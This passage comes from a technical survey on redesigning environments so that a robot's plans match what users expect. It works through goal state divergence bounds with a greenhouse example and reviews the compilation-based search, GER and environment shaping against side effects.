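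| Pail and hose, bare lamps | All six | 4 |
| Hose only, covered lamps | Watered, hose used | 2 |
| Pail and hose, covered lamps | Watered, pail used, hose used | 1 |

The greenhouse burns down whether the robot uses both tools or only the hose, but using both makes the final state slightly closer to the one the user expects, because "pail used" is then true in both states.

The next table gives the bounds for each modification, first over all plans and then over optimal plans only.

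| Modification | Lower bound, all plans | Upper bound, all plans | Lower bound, optimal plans | Upper bound, optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hose moved, so that its plan costs 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamps covered | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hose removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no modification, the robot might use the pail, which gives the lower bound of 0, or the hose alone, which gives the upper bound of 5. The hose plan is the only optimal one, so both bounds over optimal plans are 5.

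Moving the hose doesn't affect the bounds over all plans, because the robot can still fetch it. But it makes the pail plan the only optimal one, so both bounds over optimal plans fall to 0. This requires the designer to move the hose far enough that the hose plan costs more than the pail plan, which costs 4. If both plans cost 4, both are optimal and the bounds over optimal plans are 0 and 5.

With the lamps covered, the hose causes no damage, so the upper bound over all plans falls to 2. The lower bound stays at 0 because the robot can still match the user's expectation by using the pail. The hose plan is still the only optimal one, and it always differs from what the user expects in the two "used" fluents, so both bounds over optimal plans are 2.

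Once the hose is gone, every plan that waters the plants uses the pail and nothing else, so all four bounds are 0.

Which modification looks better also depends on which plans are considered. Covering the lamps gives a lower upper bound than moving the hose over all plans (2 versus 5), but moving the hose is better over optimal plans (0 versus 2).

The fluents leave out where the hose is and whether the lamps have covers. Adding these facts wouldn't change the bounds, because Sikes and colleagues apply each modification to both models. In effect, they assume that the user notices every modification. That assumption might be wrong if, for example, the user doesn't know the hose is missing until they arrive.

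The bounds also show when the robot can't avoid surprising the user. If a colleague has borrowed the pail without telling the user, the robot can only use the hose, and every bound is 5 in the unmodified greenhouse. The designer can prevent the fire and lower every bound to 2 by covering the lamps, but the robot still can't match the user's expectation.

### Which plans to count

Sikes and colleagues define the bounds over all plans. This gives the strongest guarantee, but they acknowledge that it can require larger changes to the environment than necessary. If the two models are right, the upper bound holds whatever the robot does and whatever the user expects.

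Counting only the robot's optimal plans avoids unnecessarily large changes. It also fits the first aim listed in Sikes's thesis, that the robot reach its goal by the most optimal plan possible. But the guarantee fails if the robot follows a suboptimal plan, perhaps because its planner stopped searching early. Planners that guarantee an optimal plan need more computing time, so Sikes and colleagues avoided them in their experiments.

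A compromise is to count every robot plan whose cost is within some margin of the optimum. If the designer allows a margin of 2 in the greenhouse, plans that cost up to 6 count. This includes a hose plan that costs 6, which brings the upper bound back to 5. The designer would have to move the hose a little farther to exclude that plan. The margin should depend on how far from optimal the robot's plans can be.

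Assuming that the user expects an optimal plan is riskier, because designers can't replace the user's planner. In an appendix to her thesis, Sikes suggests assuming a *noisily rational* user, who usually expects a cheap plan but sometimes expects a more expensive one:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(\pi)}}{Z}.$$

Here $c(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan in the user model, $\beta$ again expresses how reliably the user favours cheap plans, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The designer chooses a threshold $\epsilon$ and ignores any user plan with a lower probability. Since expensive plans are less likely, this is the same as ignoring every plan that costs more than

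$$C_\epsilon = \frac{-\ln(\epsilon Z)}{\beta}.$$

For example, suppose the designer has removed the hose, but the user also knows of a watering can in the shed, and fetching it has a cost of 6. We add a fluent for "can used". If the user considers only the pail plan and the can plan, and $\beta$ is 1, the user expects the pail with probability 0.88 and the can with probability 0.12.

With a threshold of 0.2, the cost limit is about 5.5, so only the pail plan counts. The robot's optimal plan also uses the pail, so both bounds are 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 raises the limit to about 6.9, and the can plan counts too. The upper bound then rises to 2, even though the greenhouse is unchanged, because a user who expected the can would find that the robot had used the pail.

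Applying the threshold to each plan separately can also rule out a likely outcome. If the robot has ten beds to water and can do so in any order, there are 3,628,800 equally efficient plans, each with a probability of at most about one in 3.6 million. A threshold of one in a thousand would exclude them all, even though they lead to the same final state and the user is almost certain to expect it.

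It makes more sense to add up the probabilities of all the plans that lead to the same state and apply the threshold to the total. The designer can then give a minimum probability that the upper bound holds. If the excluded states have a combined probability of 3%, the bound holds with at least 97% probability, provided the robot keeps to the plans counted for it and the user model is right.

### Where the user model comes from

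All of these calculations need a user model, which designers can't observe directly. Sikes and colleagues argue that designers can learn such models and reuse them for other tasks and users, but the research they cite only partly supports this.

For learning a user model, they cite *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019). In that paper's example, a warehouse robot occasionally interrupts its deliveries to visit a docking station, which puzzles a new employee, and the robot needs to work out which facts would clear up the confusion. Sreedharan and colleagues show people individual steps of the robot's behaviour, along with some facts about the robot, and ask whether each step makes sense. They use the answers to train a model that predicts whether a given step would make sense to a user who has been told certain facts.

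This is much less than the user model that goal state divergence requires, because it predicts a yes or no for each step rather than the final state the user expects. A designer could sometimes work around this by finding a robot plan in which every step gets a "yes" and treating its final state as the expected one. In the greenhouse, this would correctly pick out the pail plan. But if the pail is out on loan, no robot plan that waters the plants gets a "yes" for every step, so the designer learns nothing about what the user expects instead.

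Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a planning model can capture a user's beliefs. Sikes argues that it can, because classical planning models correspond to the way people ordinarily think about actions. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that even when a system learns a planning model from its interactions with a user, the model's assumptions and vocabulary may not fit what the user has in mind. Sarath Sreedharan co-wrote both the warehouse paper and the preprint on goal state divergence, and he supervised Sikes's thesis.

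A designer with no data could start with a guess. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) suggests assuming that the user either has a simplified version of the robot model or knows nothing about the robot model. The first assumption could work here if the simplified model keeps all the fluents the designer wants to compare. The second is of little use for measuring divergence, because a user who has no idea what the robot can do doesn't expect any particular final state.

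In *Not all users are the same*, Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021) consider it infeasible to learn a new model for every user, because this might take a lot of the user's time and the questions could change what the user believes. Instead, they assume that users fall into a few types, such as novice, intermediate and expert cooks, and that users of the same type share a model.

To find the types, which are not known in advance, Soni and colleagues ask each person whether particular steps would make sense if the robot had explained certain facts. They calculate the smallest set of facts that would make all the steps understandable to that person, and group people who need similar sets. To choose the number of groups, they count how often two people in the same group answer the same question differently. This count falls as they add groups, and they stop when adding another no longer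 reduces it much.

The method produces the same kind of yes-or-no model as before, one for each type, so the problem of the missing final state remains. Soni and colleagues' robot works out a user's type during the conversation, but a designer usually changes the environment before the user arrives. So the safest approach is to calculate the upper bound for every type and use the highest. A designer could do the same for the several possible user models that Tulli and colleagues' robot works with. Sikes and colleagues suggest something similar for robots with several tasks, where the designer can keep the highest upper bound across the tasks below a limit.

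A second type of user in the greenhouse might be an experienced gardener who knows about the hose. The gardener expects the robot to use it and splash the lamps, but believes the lamps can withstand water, so the expected final state is {watered, hose used, lamp wet}. In the unmodified greenhouse, the robot's optimal plan ends in a state that differs from this one in two fluents, "lamp broken" and "fire".

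### Fires and misplaced pails

The gardener's divergence of 2 consists of a broken lamp and a burning greenhouse. The first user's divergence with covered lamps is also 2, but that user only finds that the robot used the wrong tool.

Suppose the robot instead waters the plants with the pail. The result differs from the state the gardener expected in three fluents: the robot used the pail, it didn't use the hose, and the lamps are dry. Burning the greenhouse down differs in fewer fluents, so by this count it is closer to what the gardener expected than watering the plants safely.

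Sikes acknowledges in her thesis that she treats all fluents the same, although some contribute more than others to a dangerous final state, and leaves better ways of telling them apart to future work. The simplest remedy is to give each fluent $f$ a weight $w_f$ and add up the weights of the fluents that differ:

$$GSD_w(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \sum_{f \,\in\, GSD(\pi_H,\pi_R)} w_f.$$

If fire is weighted 100, a broken lamp 10 and everything else 1, the gardener's fire scores 110 and the safe watering scores 3. For the user who expects the pail, the hose plan scores 113 with bare lamps and 2 with covered ones. The propositions about the bounds still hold, because the maximum and minimum range over the same pairs of plans.

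Weights also help because the unweighted number depends on how finely the designer has described the world. "Lamp wet", "lamp broken" and "fire" describe one chain of events but count three times. If the designer adds "plants burnt" and "roof burnt", the first user's upper bound rises from 5 to 7, although the greenhouse is no more dangerous. A designer who adds fluents can keep the total the same by dividing the existing weight among them.

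A single weight per fluent is still too crude for some cases, because symmetric difference counts an unexpected fire and the absence of an expected fire equally, and most people are less upset by the second. The designer can instead give each fluent two weights, one for when it is unexpectedly true and one for when it is unexpectedly false. For the gardener who expected wet lamps, dry lamps would then have a weight of zero.

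A designer who never thought of fire won't give it a high weight. However, if the upper bound is 0, the final states match in every fluent, whatever the weights. Weights matter when the designer accepts some divergence and has to decide which kind.

### Recording what happened on the way

Of the six fluents, "pail used" and "hose used" record what the robot did before the final state, but "lamp wet" does not. If a lamp survives the spray and dries before the robot finishes, it counts as never having been wet.

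The recording fluents have a large effect on the table. Without "pail used" and "hose used", watering with the hose under covered lamps ends in the same state as watering with the pail, so all four bounds for covered lamps are 0 and covering the lamps does as well as removing the hose. By including "hose used", the designer therefore assumes that the user objects to the hose even when it does no damage.

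Recording more of the robot's behaviour takes more fluents. One fluent can record whether the robot has ever crossed a flower bed, but distinguishing between no crossings, one, two and more than two requires at least two fluents. Each additional fluent doubles the number of conceivable states, so adding one to the greenhouse raises the number from 64 to 128.

The user model must also contain every recording fluent, which can create differences that don't matter. For example, if the designer adds "crossed the lawn", every plan in the user model either crosses the lawn or doesn't, even though the user may never have thought about it. If the robot does the opposite, the divergence increases by 1. Giving the fluent a weight of 0 prevents this, but has the same effect as leaving the fluent out.

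## Finding the smallest sufficient change with a planner

The greenhouse has so few possible modifications that a designer can compare them all in a table. A warehouse with 20 possible modifications allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and calculating both bounds for each would take far too long. Sikes and colleagues therefore use an ordinary planner, the kind of program that finds plans for the robot, to do most of the search.

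### The design problem

Their design problem consists of the robot model, the user model, a set $U$ of available modifications, a rule that gives the two new models after any set of modifications, and a cost for each modification. A design $\xi$ is a set of modifications, and its cost $C(\xi)$ is the sum of their costs. A modification may change the initial state or the costs, preconditions or effects of the robot's actions. The formal definition also allows changes to the goal, though these would reword the request rather than change the environment.

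The solution is the cheapest design that keeps both bounds within limits the designer has chosen:

$$\min_{\xi \subseteq U} C(\xi) \quad \text{such that} \quad GD^{\downarrow}_{\xi} \le \ell \;\text{ and }\; GD^{\uparrow}_{\xi} \le u.$$

Here $\ell$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits, and the bounds are those after the modifications. Since the lower bound can never exceed the upper one, $\ell$ only matters when it is smaller than $u$.

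Sikes and colleagues assume that the modifications are independent, so the designer can make them in any order. Even the greenhouse doesn't quite satisfy this, because the designer can't move a hose after removing it.

### Two plans in one

To calculate a bound, Sikes and colleagues combine the user model and the robot model into a single planning problem, a technique called *compilation*. The combined problem has two copies of every fluent. For example, one copy of "fire" records whether there is a fire in the user model, and the other does the same for the robot model.

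A plan for the combined problem has three phases:

1. The planner carries out the user's expected plan, which changes only the user's copy of the fluents. Once the goal is true in that copy, a switching action ends the phase, and the user's copy can no longer change.
2. The planner carries out the robot's plan on the robot's copy. Another switching action ends this phase once the goal is true there too.
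3. The planner compares the copies, one fluent at a time. There are four comparison actions for each fluent: one for when it is true in both copies, one for when it is false in both, and two for when it is true in only one. Exactly one of the four is possible, and the combined goal requires a comparison for every fluent.

If the original problem has six fluents, the combined problem has 20: two copies of the original six, six that record which comparisons are complete, and two that record whose turn it is.

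Every action in the user's or robot's plan costs 1 in this calculation, whatever it costs in reality, and switching costs nothing. The costs of the comparison actions determine which bound the planner finds. If every agreement has a prohibitive cost, the cheapest combined plan has as few agreements as possible, and the number of disagreements in it is the upper bound. If every disagreement has a prohibitive cost, the cheapest plan has as few disagreements as possible, and their number is the lower bound. (The published symbols for the agreement cost and the disagreement cost swap meanings between the text and the list of actions, so an implementer should ignore the symbols.)

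Sikes and colleagues set the prohibitive cost above 2 to the power of the number of fluents in both copies. For the greenhouse this is 2¹² = 4,096, so a cost of 4,097 is enough. If watering with a tool counts as one action, the robot's plans in the unmodified greenhouse have these total costs when the user expects the pail:

| Robot's plan | Agreements | Disagreements | Total if each agreement costs 4,097 | Total if each disagreement costs 4,097 |
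|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hose only | 1 | 5 | 4,099 | 20,487 |
| Pail and hose | 2 | 4 | 8,197 | 16,391 |
| Pail only | 6 | 0 | 24,584 | 2 |

The planner picks the lowest total in each column. This gives 5 disagreements for the upper bound and 0 for the lower bound, as before.

The cost must be high enough that the planner never chooses a worse comparison to save a few actions, but 4,096 is much higher than necessary. Each copy has 64 states, and a lowest-cost plan never returns to a state it has already visited, so the two plans together have at most 126 actions. For the largest problems in Sikes's tests, which have 95 fluents, the formula gives 2¹⁹⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷, which doesn't fit in a 64-bit integer. A simpler solution is to give the user's and robot's actions a cost of 0 and each agreement or disagreement a cost of 1. The lowest-cost plan then gives the same bound without large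 numbers.

The bounds over optimal plans need a different set of costs, because the planner must not choose a suboptimal plan to make the final states more or less alike. In an appendix, Sikes proposes setting the costs of the user's actions high enough to outweigh those of the robot's actions, and the costs of the robot's actions high enough to outweigh those of the comparisons. She requires only that the new costs preserve the actions' original order by cost, which isn't enough to keep the same plans optimal. Suppose the user model allows one plan with three actions that cost 1 each and another with a single action that costs 4. The three-action plan has the lower total cost. If the new costs are 100 and 101, the actions are still in the same order, but the three-action plan now costs 300 and the single-action plan costs 101.

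Multiplying all the original costs by the same number avoids this. If the costs are whole numbers and there are $n$ fluents, a factor of $n + 1$ is enough, because the comparisons cost at most $n$ in total. In the greenhouse, the factor is 7. The user's pail plan costs 4 × 7 = 28, the robot's hose plan costs 2 × 7 = 14, and their one agreement costs 1, for a total of 43. If the robot uses the pail instead, the total is 28 + 28 + 6 = 62. The planner therefore chooses the hose for the robot and finds an upper bound of 5 over optimal plans.

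### Letting the planner choose the modifications

The same planner can also choose the design. For this, Sikes and colleagues consider only modifications that add or remove facts in the initial state, give each modification a cost of 1, and set the lower limit to 0. They argue that changes to the initial state are the easiest for a designer to make in most practical settings. Such changes can also represent other kinds of changes. For example, lamp covers change the effect of the robot's spraying, but the model can include a fact for whether the lamps have covers and make the effect depend on that fact.

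The search then works as follows:

1. The algorithm sets a budget of one modification.
2. The planner makes exactly as many modifications as the budget allows. It then looks for a user plan and a robot plan that end in identical states. It can do this without any special costs, because the algorithm simply deletes the comparison actions for disagreements.
3. If the planner succeeds, the design has a lower bound of 0. The algorithm calculates its upper bound and returns the design if this is within the limit.
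4. If the upper bound is too high, the algorithm excludes this design and the planner looks for another one with the same budget.
5. When the planner finds no more designs, the algorithm raises the budget by one and goes back to step 2.

Removing every tool cannot pass this test, because the planner needs a working plan for the robot before it can compare anything.

The published pseudo-code needs two small corrections. It starts with a budget of one, so it never checks whether the unmodified environment already meets both limits. It also accepts a design only if the upper bound equals the limit, although the definition allows any value up to it. Taken literally, it would reject removing the hose when the limit is 2, because the upper bound would be 0.

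Sikes claims that the algorithm is *sound*, meaning that any design it returns meets both limits, and *complete*, meaning that it finds such a design whenever one exists. She also claims that it returns the smallest such design. The argument for soundness is that the algorithm checks both limits before returning a design. The argument for completeness is that there are finitely many designs of each size, the planner never returns the same one twice, and the budget never has to exceed the number of fluents, because a design of that size can already set every fluent. Since the algorithm tries smaller designs first, no design smaller than the one it returns can meet the limits.

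These claims depend on the planner finding a plan whenever one exists and detecting when none does. If the planner runs out of time, the algorithm might wrongly rule out a design size that works and return a larger design.

Sikes also describes a more general version that allows a lower limit above 0 and changes to the robot's actions. The planner gets $\ell$ tokens and uses one for each disagreement, which allows up to $\ell$ disagreements. When an action is changed, its new condition depends on the design. For example, if the designer can put a padlock on the hose cupboard, taking the hose requires a key only in designs with the padlock.

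### The search in the greenhouse

Suppose the designer can move the hose, cover the lamps or remove the hose, and each change has a cost of 1. All three leave the pail available, so each has a lower bound of 0 and the planner might return any of them first.

Suppose the upper limit is 0 and the planner first returns a design that moves the hose. The upper bound over all plans is still 5, so the algorithm excludes this design. The planner next returns a design that covers the lamps, but its upper bound is 2, so the algorithm excludes it too. The planner then returns a design that removes the hose. Its upper bound is 0, so the search ends.

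With an upper limit of 2, the algorithm again excludes moving the hose but accepts covering the lamps. It would have accepted removing the hose instead if the planner had returned that design first, since both designs cost 1 and meet the limit. A designer who wants to keep the hose for the gardener could give its removal a cost of 3, but the algorithm would then have to raise the budget by cost rather than by number of modifications. Sikes gave every modification the same cost in her experiments and left different costs to future work.

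The search becomes more interesting when a colleague has borrowed the pail without telling the user. The designer now has a fourth possible modification, which is to bring the pail back. Comparing the same six fluents as before gives these bounds for every design the search might consider:

| Design | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Return the pail | 0 | 5 |
| Cover the lamps | 2 | 2 |
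| Move the hose | 5 | 5 |
| Remove the hose | No plan for the robot | No plan for the robot |
| Return the pail and move the hose | 0 | 5 |
| Return the pail and cover the lamps | 0 | 2 |
| Return the pail and remove the hose | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the lamps and move the hose | 2 | 2 |

With a budget of one change, the planner finds only one candidate, putting the pail back, because no other single change has a lower bound of 0. That candidate's upper bound is too high for a limit of either 0 or 2, so the algorithm raises the budget to two. For an upper limit of 0, it finds that putting the pail back and removing the hose is sufficient. For an upper limit of 2, covering the lamps also works in place of removing the hose.

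If the pail's owner has taken it home permanently, the search fails because no remaining design has a lower bound of 0. With a lower bound of 2, the general version immediately finds the lamp covers, which still prevent the fire. Requiring a lower bound of 0 makes the calculation easier but can rule out the only useful change.

### What the experiments measured

Sikes and colleagues tested the search on five domains from the International Planning Competition, which provides standard problems for comparing planners. The domains are Blocksworld, Depot (trucks deliver crates and hoists stack them), Elevator (an elevator takes passengers to the right floors), Logistics (trucks and planes deliver packages), and Zenotravel (planes fly people between cities).

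They chose five small problems from each domain and made five variants of each, for 125 in total. The robot model was always the original problem. They made the user model by deleting five randomly chosen facts from the initial state. Both limits were 0, and they rewrote the goals so that every plan would end in the same state.

The comparison method was an exhaustive search, which tries every possible design. Both methods used the LAMA planner on the same computer, with a 60-minute time limit. The preprint and the thesis report the same times. The table gives them in seconds for the first problem in each domain, averaged over its five variants.

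| Domain | Search with the planner | Exhaustive search | One upper-bound test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 73.8 | 387.2 | 12.6 |
| Depot | 35.6 | 188.6 | 5.0 |
| Elevator | 3.7 | 17.9 | 0.6 |
| Logistics | 33.1 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| Zenotravel | 5.1 | 23.6 | 0.7 |

The search with the planner is about five times as fast as the exhaustive search in every domain except Logistics, where it takes about two thirds as long. As the last column shows, both methods need almost 29 seconds in Logistics to show that the upper bound is 0, because the planner has to establish that no pair of plans differs in even one fluent. Without that test, the search with the planner takes about 4 seconds and the exhaustive search about 22, again a factor of five.

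Sikes and colleagues also tried letting the planner mix the user's and robot's actions instead of finishing the user's plan first. They write that the fixed order gives a small improvement, but in their table the mixed version is slightly faster on 20 of the 25 problems and slower on only four. The differences are mostly tiny, so the order seems to matter little.

We can also infer from the times how many designs each method tried. If we subtract the time for one upper-bound test from the time for the exhaustive search and divide the rest by the time for one lower-bound calculation, the result is between 31.6 and 32.9 for 22 of the 25 problems. Five modifications have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so it looks as though there were only five modifications to choose from and the exhaustive search tried all 32 combinations before it found one that worked, which was to make all five.

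The same calculation for the search with the planner gives about five to six planning runs for most problems. This is consistent with one run for each budget from one to five, plus some overhead. If so, the first four budgets were too small, and the first design with five modifications passed the upper-bound test. The algorithm would then hardly ever have excluded a design, although excluding designs is most of what it does in the greenhouse.

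The rewritten goals would explain this. If every plan in both models ends in the same state, the upper bound is 0 as soon as both models have a plan. It is as if the greenhouse user had specified the entire final state, by asking for watered plants, a used pail, an unused hose, dry and unbroken lamps, and no fire.

Sikes concludes that her methods achieved perfect alignment between the final states in all the domains tested, but she and her co-authors had constructed the problems so that five modifications would always be enough. The experiments measure how quickly a planner finds those modifications. No robot carried out a plan, and nobody asked users what they expected.

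A smaller experiment in the thesis comes closer to testing whether design reduces divergence. Sikes made three new variants of each Elevator problem by adding and removing random facts. She checked that they were still solvable, but this time didn't guarantee that any design would remove all the divergence. She then raised the budget from one modification to five and recorded the best bounds the search could achieve. Both bounds fell on average as the budget rose, and for one problem both reached 0. This is encouraging, but a larger budget should never make the best achievable result worse, and the experiment covers only one domain.

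### Changing the world or informing the user

In the main experiments, all the facts missing from the user model were true in the robot model. Suppose a user doesn't know about a truck parked at a depot. The designer can make the models match by removing the truck, which changes the world, or by adding the truck to the user model, which changes only the user's beliefs. The designer could add it to the user model by telling the user about the truck or parking it where they can see it.

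Sikes and colleagues allow changes to either model's initial state, and they don't report which facts the search added or removed. In her thesis, Sikes generally describes designs as changes to the robot's model, which suggests that the search changed the world. However, the guarantee that five modifications are enough suggests that it changed the user model. Restoring the five missing facts to the user model makes it identical to the robot model, which has a plan because it is the original competition problem. Deleting the same facts from the robot model could leave the robot with no plan, for instance if one of them is the only record of a package's location.

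The modifications in the main experiments most likely corrected the user's beliefs and left the world unchanged. Sikes and colleagues do not state this, but the way they built the problems suggests it. If so, the search produced a list of facts to tell the user. This would resemble model reconciliation, which designers could use instead of changing the environment.

Restoring a missing fact wouldn't be enough in the greenhouse. Suppose the user model lacks only the hose, and the designer tells the user about it. The user might still expect the pail while the robot uses the hose, so the upper bound over all plans stays at 5. If only optimal plans count, both bounds fall to 0, because the user now expects the robot to use the hose and start a fire, and it does. The user would presumably then change the request, but the search treats the goal as fixed, so it would report a perfect match.

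The algorithm can still work with physical changes if a designer supplies a list of modifications that someone can actually make, such as covering the lamps, instead of every fact that differs between the two models. The experiments don't show how often such a list contains a solution, or how long the search takes when the list has dozens of modifications, most of them irrelevant.

### Redesigning for other measures

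A designer may care about something other than the final state. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) presents General Environment Redesign (GER), a method that works with any measure of how good an environment is. Earlier methods, mostly for goal recognition design, relied on shortcuts that worked for only one measure.

GER first calculates a *plan library*, the plans the agent might follow. These can be the optimal plans alone or all plans whose cost is within a chosen multiple of the optimum. It then tries removing one action, then two, and so on, keeping only changes that leave every listed goal reachable. It calculates the chosen measure for each new environment and returns the best designs found when time runs out or another stopping condition is met. If several designs are equally good and equally small, GER returns all of them. A designer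 who would rather cover the lamps than lose the hose would then see both options, if GER could consider them.

Pozanco and colleagues tried eight measures. Four concern how soon an observer can identify the agent's goal or plan, or how long the agent can keep it private. The other four concern how close the agent comes to certain states on the way to its goal. In one example, an agent travels from the bottom of a small grid to the top left corner, and the designer wants to keep it away from the top right corner. Removing two actions raises its average distance from that corner from 5 steps to about 6.1. The researchers suggest using such measures to plan evacuation routes that keep people away from a volcano's danger zones.

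They generated 300 environments in five domains and paired each with all eight measures, which gave 2,400 problems. On worst case distinctiveness, the measure from the airport example, they compared GER with an earlier method from the original research on goal recognition design. GER averaged 1 to 8 seconds, depending on the domain, and the earlier method averaged 64 to 345 seconds. These averages include only the problems on which both methods found an improvement within 15 minutes, which in one of the grid domains was 8 of the 60. The measures based on distance took longer, averaging about 30 to 410 seconds, because GER had to consider more actions and do more work to evaluate each environment.

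Most of the speedup comes from the plan library. The earlier method solves new planning problems for every environment it considers, whereas GER can mostly compare plans it already has. GER also ignores actions outside the library when they cannot affect the measure.

Goal state divergence could in principle be another measure for GER, though Pozanco and colleagues didn't test it. A designer would have to add a second plan library for the user model and choose the robot's library carefully. In the greenhouse, a library of optimal plans contains only the hose plan, so removing the hose leaves no plan to evaluate, even though the robot can still use the pail. The pail plan has twice the cost of the hose plan, so the library would have to include plans with up to twice the optimal cost.

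The library may also be incomplete. Pozanco and colleagues limited it to 1,000 plans, far fewer than the robot with ten beds to water can choose from. If a plan that ends in a fire is missing from the library, the calculated upper bound could be too low. The compilation used by Sikes and colleagues avoids this problem because the planner searches for the worst pair of plans directly instead of listing all plans first.

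GER also has a slightly different objective from Sikes and colleagues, who look for the smallest change that is good enough. GER looks first for the best value of the measure and only then for the fewest changes that achieve it. If removing one action lowers the upper bound from 5 to 1 and removing four lowers it to 0, GER removes four. A designer who is satisfied with 1 would have to make GER stop as soon as it reaches that value.

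So far GER can only remove actions. It could lock away the hose, but it couldn't cover the lamps or bring back the pail. Pozanco and colleagues plan to allow changes to objects and to the initial state, which would make both possible.

A designer could use a distance-based measure, which needs no user model, to keep the greenhouse robot as far as possible from a fire. But GER requires every listed state to stay reachable, including the ones the agent should avoid. Pozanco and colleagues justify this by saying that it is usually impossible to eliminate a risk completely. In the greenhouse, removing the hose would eliminate the risk of the robot starting a fire, but it would violate GER's requirement by making the fire state unreachable.

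## Choosing changes from the robot's observed behaviour

If neither the robot model nor the user model has a fluent for dirt, searching the two models won't produce a design that keeps a rug clean. But a person who watches the robot cross the room will see the dirt straight away.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) proposes a method that relies on such a person. In its main example, a robot must push a box across a room as quickly as possible, and the quickest route crosses a rug. The robot's model includes everything that affects its speed but omits the rug, which has no effect on it, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it. If someone lays a protective sheet over the rug, the robot takes the same route and the rug stays clean.

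They call this *environment shaping*. The designer is usually the user, and a side effect is a change that the user doesn't want, whereas Klassen and colleagues counted every change not specified in the goal. The idea came partly from Amazon's warehouses, where the company improved its robots' performance by rearranging the layout, covering skylights to reduce glare and making the air conditioning blow sideways. Those changes helped the robots do their job, while environment shaping is meant to limit the side effects of doing it.

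### How a round of shaping works

The designer starts with a list of possible modifications and a configuration file, such as a map, that the robot also uses. The method then alternates between the robot and the designer:

1. The robot computes the best policy for its task and gives the designer some sample runs, each of which lists the states and actions from start to goal.
2. The designer works out the policy from the runs and estimates the penalty for its side effects. If the penalty is low enough, the process ends.
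3. Otherwise, the designer scores every modification on the list and applies the best one. If no modification scores better than leaving things alone, the process ends.
4. The robot replans in the changed environment. If it can still do its task well enough, it produces new runs and the designer returns to step 2. If it can't, the designer undoes the change and tries another.

The score of a modification $\omega$ is the reduction in the penalty minus the cost of the modification:

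$$U_\pi(\omega) = \left(N_\pi^{E} - N_\pi^{\Psi(E,\omega)}\right) - C(E,\omega).$$

Here $N_\pi^{E}$ is the penalty for policy $\pi$ in environment $E$, $\Psi(E,\omega)$ is the environment after modification $\omega$, and $C(E,\omega)$ is the cost of that modification. Penalties and costs must be in the same units, so the designer has to decide how much work it is worth doing to keep the rug clean.

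The formula assumes that the robot will keep its present policy, which may be wrong. For example, blocking access to the rug might score very well, but the robot could then replan and knock over a vase on its detour. This would show up in the new runs in the next round. The algorithm returns the environment with the lowest penalty found in any round, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't replace a better environment found earlier.

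The designer tries each modification on the original environment, not on top of earlier ones. A combination, such as covering the rug and moving the vase, therefore has to be on the list as a single modification. (Anyone who implements this should note that the published formula scores a modification against the current environment, while the algorithm applies it to the original.)

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also describe the process as a game in which the designer and the robot each make the best response to the other's last move. Neither knows the other's payoffs. The robot is unaware of the penalties, and the designer doesn't know how a change will affect the robot's policy until the robot has replanned. The game eventually ends because the designer tries each modification at most once.

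### How much worse the robot may do

A change that keeps the rug clean may force the robot to take a longer route. The *slack* $\delta_A$ is the largest loss the designer will accept in the robot's performance on its own task. If $V^*(s_0 \mid E_0)$ is the best expected reward in the original environment and $V^{\pi'}(s_0 \mid E')$ is the expected reward of the robot's new policy in the changed one, then

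$$V^*(s_0 \mid E_0) - V^{\pi'}(s_0 \mid E') \le \delta_A.$$

With a slack of less than 2, a designer who removed the hose from the greenhouse would have to put it back, because removing it raises the minimum plan cost by 2. Covering the lamps would be allowed even with zero slack.

The designer also sets a *tolerance* $\delta_D$, the penalty below which side effects are not worth fixing. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use the two limits to define how good a change is.

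Shaping is *admissible* if the robot can still do its task within the slack and the side effects are no worse than before. Leaving the environment unchanged always meets this standard. Shaping is *proper* if it is admissible and brings the penalty within the tolerance. It is *robust* if the penalty stays within the tolerance for every policy the robot could follow within the slack, not just the one it follows now.

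Moving the rug off the robot's route is admissible and may even be proper. But the change isn't robust if the rug now lies on another route that is just as short, because the robot could take that route instead. Removing the rug is robust because no policy can then dirty it. Robust shaping amounts to considering every plan that is no further from the optimum than the slack allows.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that their algorithm always produces admissible shaping. It can't guarantee proper shaping, because the list may contain no modification that reduces the penalty enough, or only one whose drawbacks outweigh the benefit. The proof assumes that the designer knows the robot's exact policy and is willing to try every modification. A designer who has seen only a few runs may misjudge the penalty and make matters worse without noticing.

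### Changes that leave the policy alone

An advantage of covering the rug with a sheet is that the robot behaves exactly as it did before. A modification that leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged is called *policy-preserving*.

Let $F_P$ be the features of the environment on which the robot's policy depends, and $F_D$ the features that the designer changes. The modification is policy-preserving if the two sets have nothing in common:

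$$F_D \cap F_P = \emptyset.$$

The robot computes its policy from the features in $F_P$, so if none of them has changed, it solves the same problem as before and arrives at the same policy. The proof requires the robot to break ties in a fixed way, because a robot that chooses at random between two equally short routes might switch even if nothing had changed.

In the box-pushing example, the robot's state consists of its two coordinates and whether it is pushing the box. The state doesn't include the rug, so covering, moving or removing the rug preserves the policy. Blocking access to the rug doesn't preserve it, because that changes where the robot can go. In the greenhouse, the lamp covers preserve the policy of a robot that ignores lamps. Moving the hose is meant to make the robot choose the pail, so it works only if it changes the policy.

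An owner who has already tested a robot can welcome such changes, since the tested policy stays in use. The proposition guarantees that the robot makes the same decisions, but they lead to the same results only if its model includes everything that physically affects the task. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's conclusion that the robot is guaranteed to complete its task with zero slack after such a change therefore depends on the sheet. If the sheet bunches up under the box, nothing in the robot's model changes, so the robot keeps its policy and gets stuck.

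As Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 journal article, it is also hard to predict which changes will leave the robot's policy unchanged. This depends on a model the designer doesn't have. The designer can compare runs before and after a change, but by then the robot has already done the replanning that a policy-preserving change was meant to avoid.

### Covering the rug or removing it

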